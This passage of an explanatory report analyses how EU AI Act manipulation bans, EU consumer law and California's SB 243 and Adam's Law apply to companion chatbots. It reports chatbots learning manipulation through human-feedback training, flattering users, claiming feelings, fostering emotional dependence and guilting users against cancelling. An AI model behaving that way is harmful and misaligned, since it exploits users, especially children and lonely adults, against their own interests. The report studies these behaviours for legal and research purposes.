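3. The techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour substantially, or had that effect. They must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
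4. The resulting behaviour caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Under the guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback rewards them, as happened with simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The best evidence on this point would be training records and internal tests, which outside researchers seldom see.

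The third condition depends on what people would have decided without the technique, so a randomised trial is the natural way to prove it. The European Commission wants authorities to consider the average member of the group that the system targets, though they may look at particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. Authorities can act before the effect occurs if it is likely. Existing trials have found changes in opinions, intentions and where people seek advice, but none of these is the same as an impaired ability to decide.

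Significant harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and an authority should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of the guidelines' examples, an app uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. This closely matches the worries about companion apps. But the average effects in the trials of flattering and relationship-seeking chatbots are probably too small to qualify. The psychiatric cases are severe enough, but they rarely show that the chatbot caused the harm.

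The partisan chatbot would probably fall outside the ban. Changing someone's opinion about basic income does not harm their health or finances, and covert persuasion produced only a tiny shift, which is hardly a substantial distortion. The guidelines also call for interpreting the bans narrowly, because violating the bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

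A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority must prove distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not that these people's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Loneliness does not count as a specific social or economic situation, so a lonely adult with no listed vulnerability is protected only by the general ban.

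European consumer law may be easier to use when money is involved. It prohibits unfair commercial practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase, and nobody has to prove that the practice actually did so. For example, a companion app might tell users it will be heartbroken if they cancel their subscription. An experiment that randomly showed or hid that message and counted cancellations could provide direct evidence of its effect.

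### California's two laws

California regulates companion chatbots more specifically. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong conclude that the definition probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

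Senate Bill 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. Until the end of 2026, it also requires extra protections for users the company knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break.

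Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law on 10 September 2026. It bears the name of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, and OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that admit children to take reasonable measures against a list of behaviours. The chatbot should not:

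- praise a child excessively or out of proportion to the context
- simulate romantic interest, or claim to have feelings
- encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discourage breaks, or suggest that the child needs to come back often.

By default, a child's chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to the next and will limit use to one hour a session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide, the company must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents, but that is only one of the two options.

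The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and on that date removes the old law's special rules for minors, including the break reminders. Most of the new duties do not start until 1 July. The text therefore appears to leave a six-month gap in which neither set of rules for children applies, though the general duties on disclosure and self-harm continue.

| Legal route | Status in December 2026 | What has to be proved | Could present evidence prove it? |
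|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit under Senate Bill 243 | In force | A breach, such as a missing self-harm procedure, that injured the person | The breach, often; the injury's cause, rarely |
| Public prosecutor under Adam's Law | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | A breach, such as failing to take reasonable measures against flattery; no injury needed | Probably, from chatbot tests and company records |
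| Lawsuit by a child or parent under Adam's Law | As above | A breach that caused actual harm; emotional harm must amount to serious distress | Only with strong evidence about the individual case |

Researchers are best placed to help when a prosecutor brings the case, because they can send a chatbot the same messages from a simulated 13-year-old a thousand times and count how often it flatters or declares its love. Courts will still have to decide when praise is out of proportion and which measures were reasonable. Penalties run up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million.

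Families who sue have to show that a chatbot caused the harm, usually to the standard of more likely than not. Statistics alone will rarely be enough. If chatbots raised the risk of psychosis among their users by 5%, 100 of every 105 cases would have happened anyway, so the chance that a chatbot caused any particular case would be just under 5%. The risk would have to more than double for statistics alone to meet that standard, though a transcript or a doctor's testimony could raise the chance in an individual case. A European authority would have an easier task because it can act on likely harm to a group without identifying which members a chatbot harmed, but it would still need evidence that the 5% increase was real.

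### Age checks and the missing evidence on children

Adam's Law is about children, but it will also affect adults because companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly receive an age range from the phone's operating system. Websites may have to use facial analysis or an identity document, since draft state rules do not accept a user's stated age. Companies could turn away an adult who refuses the check, or provide a chatbot designed not to flatter or flirt. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public.

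The argument for restriction is stronger for children than for adults, because few people think a 12-year-old should decide alone how attached to become to a product. But the evidence is weaker, because the main trials of flattering and friendly chatbots recruited adults, and what researchers know about children comes largely from surveys and individual cases. From July 2027, companies that let children use their chatbots will have to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed one, and cite the research they consulted. Large companies will also need an independent audit by 2029. The public will see only a summary of each audit, so outside researchers may not be able to use all the evidence about children that the law produces.
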